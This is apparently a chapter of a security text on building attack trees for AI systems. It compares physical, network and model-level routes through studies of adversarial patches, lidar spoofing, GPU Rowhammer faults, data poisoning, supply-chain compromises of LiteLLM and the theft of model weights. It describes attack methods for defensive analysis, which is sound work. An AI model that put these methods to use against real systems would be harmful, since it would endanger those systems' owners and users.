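  - Mixed: fool the lock with a photograph (AND)
    - Obtain an administrator's password
    - Switch off the liveness check
    - Show the camera a photograph of an employee

Following an employee through the door is a physical route because it depends only on being there when the door is open. It would work even if the model were perfect and the passwords unguessable. Standing at the door is not enough to make a route physical, since every route ends with someone walking through the door.

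On the network route, the model also works correctly. It compares the intruder's face with the intruder's own record and finds a match.

The attacker needs a similar model for the model-level route because they can hardly spend hours testing glasses at the door, so they have to design them against a substitute. An analyst could turn "obtain a similar model" into an OR node, with branches for downloading a published model and buying the same product. If the attacker instead unscrews the device from the wall and copies its model, the route becomes mixed because that step is physical.

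The mixed route in the outline begins with a stolen password and ends with an input to the camera. Once the liveness check is off, the attacker may need only a printed photograph instead of carefully designed glasses. Marshall and colleagues describe this kind of combination when they warn that neglecting traditional security threats helps to enable attacks specific to AI. An attacker with the password could instead enrol a new face, which takes one fewer step, so the photograph makes sense mainly where someone checks new enrolments against the payroll but nobody checks the settings.

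The password appears in two branches, so they are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the total probability of success look too high. The cost of the cheapest attack is still correct here, because the branches meet at an OR node and the attacker pays for only one of them. Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes both routes harder, although it has no effect on the glasses or on an employee who holds the door. A later section adds costs to this tree.

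### What attack catalogues supply

The outline has only four routes because its purpose is to show the structure. Analysts can find more in public catalogues of known attacks. The most detailed one for AI is *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS divides attacks into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Each of its case studies lists the techniques used against a particular system.

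The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases and wider coverage of language models and AI agents. It reports that one collaboration with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. CyberDefenders' guide for security staff, *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, lists 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. *What is MITRE ATLAS?* by the security company Expel, updated in August 2026, gives the same numbers of tactics and techniques and also counts 77 sub-techniques.

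Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. CyberDefenders explains that an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system looks like any other intruder. The count is only weak evidence for the view that much of an attack on AI is conventional, because it doesn't measure how often attackers use each tactic or what it costs.

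An analyst uses a catalogue mainly as a source of branches to consider. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access* defines one ATLAS technique as influencing a model by changing the place where its data comes from. Someone who thinks of AI attacks as purely digital could easily miss it. Cunningham and Dotter mention a new filter that separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which helps the analyst decide what to examine first.

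ATLAS does not follow the sorting rule, so the analyst has to re-sort its routes. Its tactic "AI Model Access" puts physical, network and model-level routes under one heading, ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical surroundings where data is collected. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Model Access* notes that an attacker may need to get into the computer that houses the model, or may use a public service.

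OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes shorter lists, including a Top 10 for applications built on language models. CyberDefenders recommends ATLAS for techniques and real cases. For vocabulary and framing risks, it recommends OWASP's list and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

None of these catalogues can supply the AND and OR nodes for a particular building. An ATLAS case study shows how several techniques worked together, but only against the system in that case. To draw the tree for the lock, an analyst has to find out whether the administrator's password also controls the liveness check, whether the device ever trains on the faces it enrols, and whether anyone reviews the list of users. A catalogue of attacks on AI is also unlikely to include the first branch of the outline, which is following an employee into the building.

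## Physical routes: objects, sensors and hardware

Besides following an employee through a door, an attacker who can reach an AI system's surroundings can change the scene in front of a sensor with a sticker, a printed patch or a projected image. They can also disturb the sensor itself with light or radio waves, or tamper with the hardware that runs the model.

Changing the scene usually takes the least equipment. The attacker designs a pattern in advance, needs a few minutes beside the object, and can be far away when the pattern takes effect. The sorting rule counts a patch on the attacker's own vehicle as a model-level route, like the printed glasses, but distance, angle and light hinder it just as they hinder a patch on someone else's road sign.

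### RAND's attempt to hide a vehicle

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how useful such patches would be in a war. In its scenario, the US military is searching for a valuable enemy asset. AI analyses camera pictures, radar images and intercepted communications. People check only what the AI flags, so if it misses the asset, nobody may look at it.

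The study leaves out attacks that alter pictures inside the military's own network, because an enemy who had broken in that far could do more destructive things.

The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small neural network to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and it got 73 per cent right. They then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about the model. An attacker without a copy of the model had to work from a substitute.

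| What the attacker knew | Percentage points lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the design | 63 | 10% |
| The design only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model did only 10 points worse, so secrecy was a weak defence. Zhang and colleagues still advise the military to protect its parameters and training data, because an attacker without them has to collect and label their own pictures. They also tried splitting the training data to make three models, so that the military could replace one if an enemy stole it. But each model had less data to learn from and was more vulnerable. Under the attack that required no knowledge, its accuracy was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data.

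These attacks changed every pixel digitally, which an attacker cannot do by altering a physical object. To test a physical attack, the researchers drove a Jeep through dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They then ran the video through three detection models, each trained on a different set of overhead images. The researchers designed the patches with full knowledge of the models, which favoured the attacker.

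The patches reduced detection almost to zero in a digital test, but on the real Jeep they worked only when the camera was at low altitude. At 100 feet, they could make a model mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against real surveillance from much further away, which is too large for a vehicle to carry.

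The paper reports no detection rates for the physical patches, and one model often mistook the Jeep for a building even without them. The trial is therefore better evidence that distance matters than of how well a patch works up close.

They also calculate that a patch on a moving vehicle would fail even if it fooled the model in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look very similar, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

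For radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Placing one on each vehicle lowered a detector's score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors placed at random had no effect, and retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back to 56. The bright spots would also show a human analyst where to look.

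For intercepted speech, the researchers compared an adversarial attack with cruder ways of altering a recording. The target was a model that identifies speakers of Mandarin:

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10 per cent did considerable damage, and people couldn't hear the difference. This supports the study's finding that easier non-adversarial methods often exist, but the comparison is unfair because the adversarial noise was designed to fool transcription software. Against that software, the noise succeeded every time when the researchers supplied the recording as a file, but failed when they played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. Zhang and colleagues mention a newer attack that succeeded 70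 to 100 per cent of the time over the air, though such tests typically take place in a quiet room with the speaker next to the microphone.

Combining the three sources should make hiding harder, because a printed patch does not affect radar or intercepted speech, but the extra sensors help only if the software combines their information properly. The researchers did not attack a combined system, but they do show how one can fail without an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

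The study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the US military less than academic research implies. It did not test decoys, which make a model detect something that isn't there.

### When it pays to go unnoticed

Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar argument using the example of a knocked-over stop sign. An adversarial sticker takes expertise to design and may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over, or covering it with a bag, works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing ones.

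This argument is strong if the attacker needs to succeed only once. But Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. Suppose knocking a sign down costs $10 and a repair crew puts it back the next day, while a sticker costs $2,000 to design and stays up for a year. Someone who wants to cause a single crash will knock the sign down. Keeping it down for a year would cost $3,650 and risk getting caught 365 times, so the sticker becomes the better choice.

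A sticker can also fool self-driving cars while human drivers still stop at the sign. This suits an attacker who wants to discredit self-driving cars, and traffic looks normal to anyone watching. Going unnoticed also matters in the RAND scenario. Once the military discovers an adversarial pattern, it can easily train its model to recognise it, so the enemy may be able to use the pattern only once.

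All of this assumes that the sticker works on the whole car.

### From a fooled model to a fooled car

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader in a car. Most research, however, measured how often a model on its own missed an altered sign in single video frames. A car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the system only has to recognise the sign in time for the car to brake.

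Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a car fails to stop when its detection model misses a stop sign in some video frames. They printed full-size stop signs with some of the most effective published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detection models found them. They then simulated a car with the usual software for object tracking, planning and control, and made it miss the sign at the same rates.

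The attacks had success rates of 5 to 71 per cent against the models alone, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weakest at the distances where the car had to detect the sign to stop in time. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the models still detected the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

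The attack also had less effect than the 71 per cent figure suggests. That figure is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and that model could not detect even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away. The paper's figures imply that it would have missed an unaltered sign about 66 per cent of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

The earlier attacks had failed largely because their designers targeted the model without considering the rest of the car. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the car approaches, which raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points.

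Commercial cars are a harder target because their makers keep the models secret. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four recent cars from popular brands. They drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, and did not measure whether the car braked.

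Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign reader, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent against unfamiliar models. An analyst who assigned the higher figure to a leaf would overstate the chance of success against these cars almost eightfold. But the right figure may be close to 100 per cent for an attacker who knows that the target drives the vulnerable car.

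Three of the four cars stored a sign once they had detected it. One second in view was enough, and the car kept the record until it passed the spot, even when the researchers had hidden the sign for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, like an AND node, while an attack that fakes a sign has to succeed only once, like an OR node.

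Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attack that fakes a sign with only 10 per cent probability at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Results for hiding objects, including RAND's, may therefore make physical attacks in general look harder than they are.

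Storing signs can't fully explain why the attacks on commercial cars failed. The one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, while the car fooled by two attacks did store them.

Some attacks do affect driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could react. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on end-to-end planners, models that turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. On one recorded drive, the patch raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. Across all the recorded drives tested, one planner's rate of dangerous near-collisions rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. These tests used recordings, so they are weaker evidence than a road trial, but they suggest that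 the reassuring results from older designs may not apply to newer ones.

### Disturbing the sensor

An attacker who interferes with a sensor usually has to bring electronic equipment and keep it working while the sensor is in range. Lidar is the most studied target among vehicle sensors. An attacker can fire laser pulses at it to make it detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones.

An attacker who sends false signals to a lidar sensor has to get their timing and direction right. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, notes that a moving vehicle is harder to deceive than a parked one because the false signal has to stay synchronised with the vehicle's motion. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) says that recording a lidar's pulses and replaying them is difficult in practice because the sensor receives signals only from certain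 angles.

The attack in *SLAMSpoof* (2025) uses a laser device beside the road to try to make a vehicle misjudge its own position and leave its lane. The attacker has to know the vehicle's route and which lidar it uses. A self-driving bus is a natural target because its route is predictable. The vehicle must also work out its position from lidar alone, without motion sensors or satellite navigation.

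In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger lidar spoofing attack that also works in cities and indoors, where lidar has many landmarks to recognise and earlier attacks often failed. They also found that motion sensors already common in self-driving vehicles can detect the false signals and limit the error in position.

A disturbed sensor does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, traces each attack from the sensor to its effect on the road. To cause a collision by hiding an object from lidar, the attacker has to keep it hidden almost continuously while the vehicle is close to it, and the vehicle has to rely on its lidar over its other sensors. In an attack tree, these conditions belong under an AND node. Having several sensors is not a complete defence, because the 2024 overview also describes an attack by Hallyburton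 and colleagues that misled camera and lidar together.

Attackers can also fool lidar without any electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the sensor's own beams, which made objects appear in or disappear from the lidar data. In a simulator, this led the driving software Autoware to behave dangerously. Placing a mirror changes the scene itself, so the attacker needs no synchronised laser.

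Radio interference works on many kinds of sensor, but its effect depends on distance. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024) lists the signal's frequency, power and duration, and the antenna's distance and angle, as the factors that determine the effect on a camera. *PowerRadio* (2024) reports that an earlier wireless attack used 200 watts to send false voice commands to a microphone from at most 4 metres away, and that interference with image sensors had reached only 50 centimetres. An attacker within 50 centimetres of a camera could usually cover the lens instead. *PowerRadio*'s own attack sent the interference through the electrical wiring, which let it reach 15 metres and work from the other side of a wall.

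### Tampering with the hardware

An attacker can change how a model behaves by altering its parameters in a computer's memory. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes several physical ways to do this. A laser can alter data precisely, but the attacker has to open the chip's packaging and use specialised equipment. One laser attack needed 5 to 15 separate faults and worked less well on larger networks. Disturbing the chip's clock signal or power supply leaves the packaging intact but still requires access to the device.

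Altering the device's chip would be a strange way to get through the office door, because someone who could open the device could probably also reach the cable to the door controller. It makes more sense for an attacker who wants a hidden, lasting change, or who can get at the device before it is installed.

Some attacks on hardware need no physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from the rows beside them, which can change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The attacker has to run an ordinary program on a GPU the victim is also using, which can happen when cloud customers share one. The fault is physical, but the sorting rule makes this a network route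 because the attacker needs only an account.

A single changed bit reduced one image model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The computer stores each parameter in a form of scientific notation, and the change affected the most significant bit of the exponent. Changing that bit typically multiplies the parameter by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Two other changes affected less significant digits and did almost no harm. An attacker can't choose freely which bit to change, but Lin and colleagues needed only about eight attempts to make a change that destroyed the models' accuracy.

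The attack worked only with the GPU's error correction switched off. This feature repairs single changed bits, but it slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent, and many systems leave it off. The researchers found no changed bits on two other GPUs they tested.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the method more powerful in *GPUBreach*. Again with error correction off, they used changed bits to gain control of all the GPU's memory and then of the computer it was in. An attacker with that much control has little need to fool the model. The researchers could reduce a model's accuracy to zero without touching its parameters, by altering one instruction in the mathematical software it relied on. They could also copy a language model's parameters and steal cryptographic keys.

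Error correction is no longer a complete defence either. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the GPU used in the earlier attacks, compared with a previous best of 758. With that many errors, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block of memory, which is more than error correction can repair. With error correction on, the GPU crashed about once an hour, and the researchers showed that an attacker could still gain unauthorised privileges.

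All three demonstrations used workstation GPUs, which some cloud companies also rent out. Many GPUs in large data centres use a different type of memory, and *GPUBreach* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on those GPUs. To build an attack tree, the analyst therefore needs to know which GPU runs the model and who else can run programs on it.

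## Network routes: accounts, software and suppliers

Attackers who take a network route can work from another country. They need a way into a computer, an account or a supplier, but they may not need to know anything about machine learning. Schneier's 2020 essay, reprinted on the blog Schneier on Security, gives a simple example.

### Swapping "gun" and "turtle"

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image model classified as a gun from any angle. Schneier asks what would happen if somebody instead broke into the system and swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle".

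A typical image classifier gives each picture a category number, and ordinary software looks up that number in a list of names. If f(x) is the number the model gives to picture x, and N is the list, the user sees the name N(f(x)).

A model that is robust to altered images gives the same number after any small change δ:

f(x + δ) = f(x)

An intruder who swaps two names in N does not change f. The model would score the same on the pixel test, but the system would report guns as turtles. Making the model more robust would not prevent this, because it improves only f.

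Schneier calls the swap far easier than the printed turtle and says the software would never detect it, because it has only the labels people gave it. But the swap is easy only for someone who can already write to the right file, and the essay doesn't estimate how hard it is to get that access. The owners might also notice, because every gun and every turtle would be mislabeled. They could catch the swap by regularly testing the running system on a few pictures with known labels. That check would miss the printed turtle, which causes an error only when it is in view.

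### What an intruder gains at each stage

The list of names is one of many files an intruder might change. Smith and Ingram review the others in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They judge that break-ins are often more practical than mathematical attacks on models, "assuming cyber access". Someone building an attack tree can't assume that access and has to include the money and effort needed to gain it.

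An intruder who can write to the training data, or who breaks into the company that supplies it, can poison the model, but the model won't change until the developers next train it.

Attackers can get quicker results through code packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that developers download from public stores such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). A malicious package can do whatever the person who installs it is allowed to do. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. The installation program gave the PyPI package priority over the real one, which was kept elsewhere. The malicious package sent the attackers user names, private files and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords.

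Downloaded model files can be just as dangerous. Many developers start with a model that someone else has trained, and one common file format, Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as the file is opened, before the model makes any predictions. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that others were still turning up there a year later. Some newer software won't run code from model files, but Keras, a popular library, kept its unsafe way of loading older models so that they would still work.

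Companies usually keep finished models in a registry, a database of versions and their settings. Read access to the registry is enough to copy a model, but an intruder with write access can replace one with an altered version, which the company's own software may then install. Replacing a model is faster than poisoning the training data because the intruder doesn't have to wait for the next training run.

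The serving software receives each request, passes it to the model and returns the answer. An intruder who controls it can read users' questions and change the answers. One such program is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives an organisation a single connection to models from many companies. In 2026 LiteLLM's developers fixed a flaw in the code that checks users' keys. The flaw could cause the database to run text from a request as a command. Another flaw let outsiders reach some management functions without logging in, but only on installations that met three conditions.

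API keys are often worth more to an attacker than the software. An API key is a long password that one program sends to another, and anyone who has it can do what its owner can, such as use an expensive model and charge it to the owner.

Logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity, can expose keys. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that one of its optional checks on requests could copy users' keys into its logs in readable form. Administrators with access to spending records could see the keys, and so could anyone with access to the connected monitoring system. The company lists the duration of the leak as unknown. The leak was accidental and did not involve the model, but an intruder who could read only the logs might have obtained keys that gave access to much more.

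### From an exposed web server to a changed prediction

In a large network, an analyst can't easily work out by hand how all these gains combine. MulVAL, an open-source tool, does this automatically. The analyst gives it facts about the network, many of which come from scanning programs and public databases of software flaws, and it applies rules such as this one:

the attacker can reach a program, and the program has a flaw that can be exploited remotely → the attacker can run code on that computer

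The conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule. The result is an attack graph with the same logic as an attack tree. A rule is an AND node because all its conditions must hold, and a conclusion is an OR node because any one of several rules may lead to it.

MulVAL originally had no facts about machine learning. It could deduce that an intruder was able to change a certain file, but not that the file contained training data and that changing it would affect a model on another computer. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) added such facts in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They listed 15 parts of a typical system, from the store of raw data to the software that monitors the model's performance. They then described how data moves between the parts, what an attacker could read or change, and which conditions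 each attack on a model requires.

They tested the extension on a small invented network. A company runs a public website and an online prediction service, and an internal database called a feature store contains the prepared training data. The tool found this chain:

1. The attacker can reach the web server from the internet, as any visitor can.
2. A flaw in the web server's software lets the attacker run code on it.
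3. The firewall allows the web server to connect to the feature store, so the attacker can now connect to it too.
4. A flaw in the feature store lets the attacker change the training data.
5. The company trains a new model on that data every hour. The attacker adds examples that make the new model misjudge certain inputs, then submits one of those inputs to the prediction service.

The firewall works as the company configured it, and the attacker never accesses the computer that trains the model. The rule for the last step has ten conditions, including that the attacker must have similar data to prepare the poisoned examples and that the company must keep retraining its model.

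To calculate the risk, Bitton and colleagues multiply the probability that a chain succeeds by a score for its impact. The two software flaws have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.61, and the poisoning has 0.35:

0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

The tool also found a model-level route. The attacker uses the prediction service like any customer and searches for an input that the model gets wrong. This has less impact but requires only one uncertain step:

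0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

The model-level route therefore carries twice the risk, and Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with it first. This is a counterexample to Schneier's claim, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The probabilities come from a scale with only three values, not from counts of real attacks. The example also assumes that the intruder does something difficult after breaking in. If the feature store contained the list of category names as well, the intruder could swap two of them, and the chance of success would rise to 0.71 × 0.61, or 0.43. The network route would then come first if the impact score stayed at 0.66, which gives a risk of 0.29, but not if the impact score were the lower 0.33, which gives a risk of 0.14.

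The example also leaves out a common safeguard, trying each new model on a small share of real requests before relying on it. Eight security experts whom Bitton and colleagues consulted thought such trials make attacks much harder. Adding these trials would probably lower the risk of the poisoning chain further.

### Three attacks from 2026

Real attackers often have simpler aims than changing a prediction. In three documented attacks from 2026, they planted malicious software in packages that AI developers use. Two of the attacks involved LiteLLM, which is an attractive target because, as a gateway, it holds the most valuable keys in an organisation's AI system (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*).

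The first attack, in March, began with a supplier. LiteLLM's build process used Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the process always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking it. When attackers released a malicious version, LiteLLM's computers installed it automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers apparently used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so inspecting it would not have revealed the attack.

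The malicious versions searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM says these versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says PyPI did not block them until 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version, and users are safer relying on that longer period.

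FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI to the LiteLLM attack. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the owner's account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, which may have been an attempt to delay the response. LiteLLM was one of several victims. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that started with Trivy on 19 March and reached the package of the communications company Telnyx on 27 March.

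In May, attackers in another campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official package for connecting to models from the French company Mistral. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the Mistral package. The security company Aikido discovered the campaign on 11 May. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service directly and doesn't use the package.

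Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not cancel the key. In October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and take a token, a type of digital pass, that gave control of all the company's code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker used the key as an ordinary password, and the AI agents were not the weak point.

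On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version. According to Cornelißen, it was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and ready-to-run copies on two other sites remained affected for nearly an hour longer. The program stole passwords, cloud credentials and the AI service keys in the gateway's database, and installed a backdoor. Martin cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims may be quite different, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

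Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. So the attacker did care about the models, but wanted to use them at someone else's expense rather than fool them.

The October attack also shows how controls that look independent can share a weakness. LiteLLM said at first that the attacker had to overcome several independent controls. Two days later, its staff members Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced three stolen GitHub tokens to the one master key. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. In an attack tree, submitting and approving are two branches of an AND node. An analyst who counted the full cost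 of stealing a token in both branches would overestimate the attack's cost, as in the earlier example of the shared password.

Defences that worked in one attack would have failed in another. In March, users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copy were safe because it specified the exact version of every package. That would not have protected them in October, when the attackers replaced the ready-to-run copies. Smith and Ingram recommend checking digital signatures on downloaded models, and developers often check them on packages too. But a signature shows only who released the software, and in October LiteLLM's own system had signed the malicious version.

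None of the three attacks required fooling a model. But they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are, because two of them hit the same company, which is unusually open about its failures.

### Copying the weights

A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy of them, knows the model's design and has suitable computers can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. Copying is also far cheaper than training. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with such a model. RAND also cites news reports of leaked models from Meta and Mistral, and considers that at least one of these leaks permanently released a model that was among the best then available.

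The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights. They included a method only if they found evidence of its use in real attacks or the experts vouched for it.

| Category | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
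| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login system |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific methods | 5 | Copying the model through queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in the building |
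| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising code that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only two of the 38 methods clearly count as model-level routes. Both copy the model by querying it, as the next section explains. But RAND deliberately left out attacks that wouldn't help to steal weights, such as poisoning the training data, so this proportion applies only to theft. The count also doesn't show which method is cheapest.

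Experts disagree about whether it is easier to steal a model's file or to copy the model through queries. Schneier claims that if attackers can steal a model through queries, they can steal it more easily by breaking into the computer that stores it. The eight experts whom Bitton and colleagues consulted rated access to a deployed model's file as the hardest capability for an attacker to obtain, and they ranked copying through queries among the most severe attacks because it requires so little of the attacker. Which method is easier probably depends on how well the owner protects the file. A stolen file also gives the attacker an exact copy, while queries often yield only an imitation.

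RAND's experts also rated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. They largely agreed about ordinary computer break-ins, but most agreed only that the feasibility of the AI-specific methods was very uncertain. Leaf values for ordinary break-ins are therefore likely to be more reliable than those for attacks on the model.

According to the study, it is also a mistake to put a single price on an attack. A newcomer might pay $500,000 for an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. The correct leaf value therefore depends on what the attacker already has.

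RAND then defines five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the top three also require several independent layers of defence:

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
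| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

SL1 requires measures such as two-step logins and access records. At SL3, a company sharply limits who can work with the weights and lets them do so only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is in use. RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

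Strength in one category can't make up for weakness in another, because the categories are often separate ways to reach the weights. In an attack tree, they belong under an OR node. If a company guards its main servers perfectly but leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal that copy instead.

The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave makes them slow to copy. At SL4, the hardware enforces such a limit. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying one terabyte takes over 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hinder legitimate work.

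Slow connections give much less protection to the ideas behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work to the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They identify 44 methods of attack and define five security levels that build on those for weights. A technique may be simple enough to explain in a conversation, and it exists in code, documents and people's heads, so a company can't lock it in one place. Participants in the study considered human intelligence, which means getting information from people, highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

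The main proposed defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest security levels, a company may also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, which would make their work harder. A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its techniques. However, protecting the techniques also requires adequate security for the weights, because a thief who has the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

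## Model-level routes: inputs, queries and training data

On a model-level route, the attacker uses only what is open to everyone: an input the system accepts, a query it answers, or a web page its developers may collect for training. This access is often easy to get, whereas most ways of stealing a model's weights require a break-in, a bribe or a visit to the building. However, the attacker can't be sure in advance how the model will respond.

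### Four attacks through ordinary access

| Attack | What goes in | What the attacker must know | Attempts | What comes out | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An altered picture, recording or file | The model, a similar model, or the model's answers to queries | One if prepared on a copy, otherwise often hundreds | A wrong answer for that input | Secret parameters, query limits, other checks on the input |
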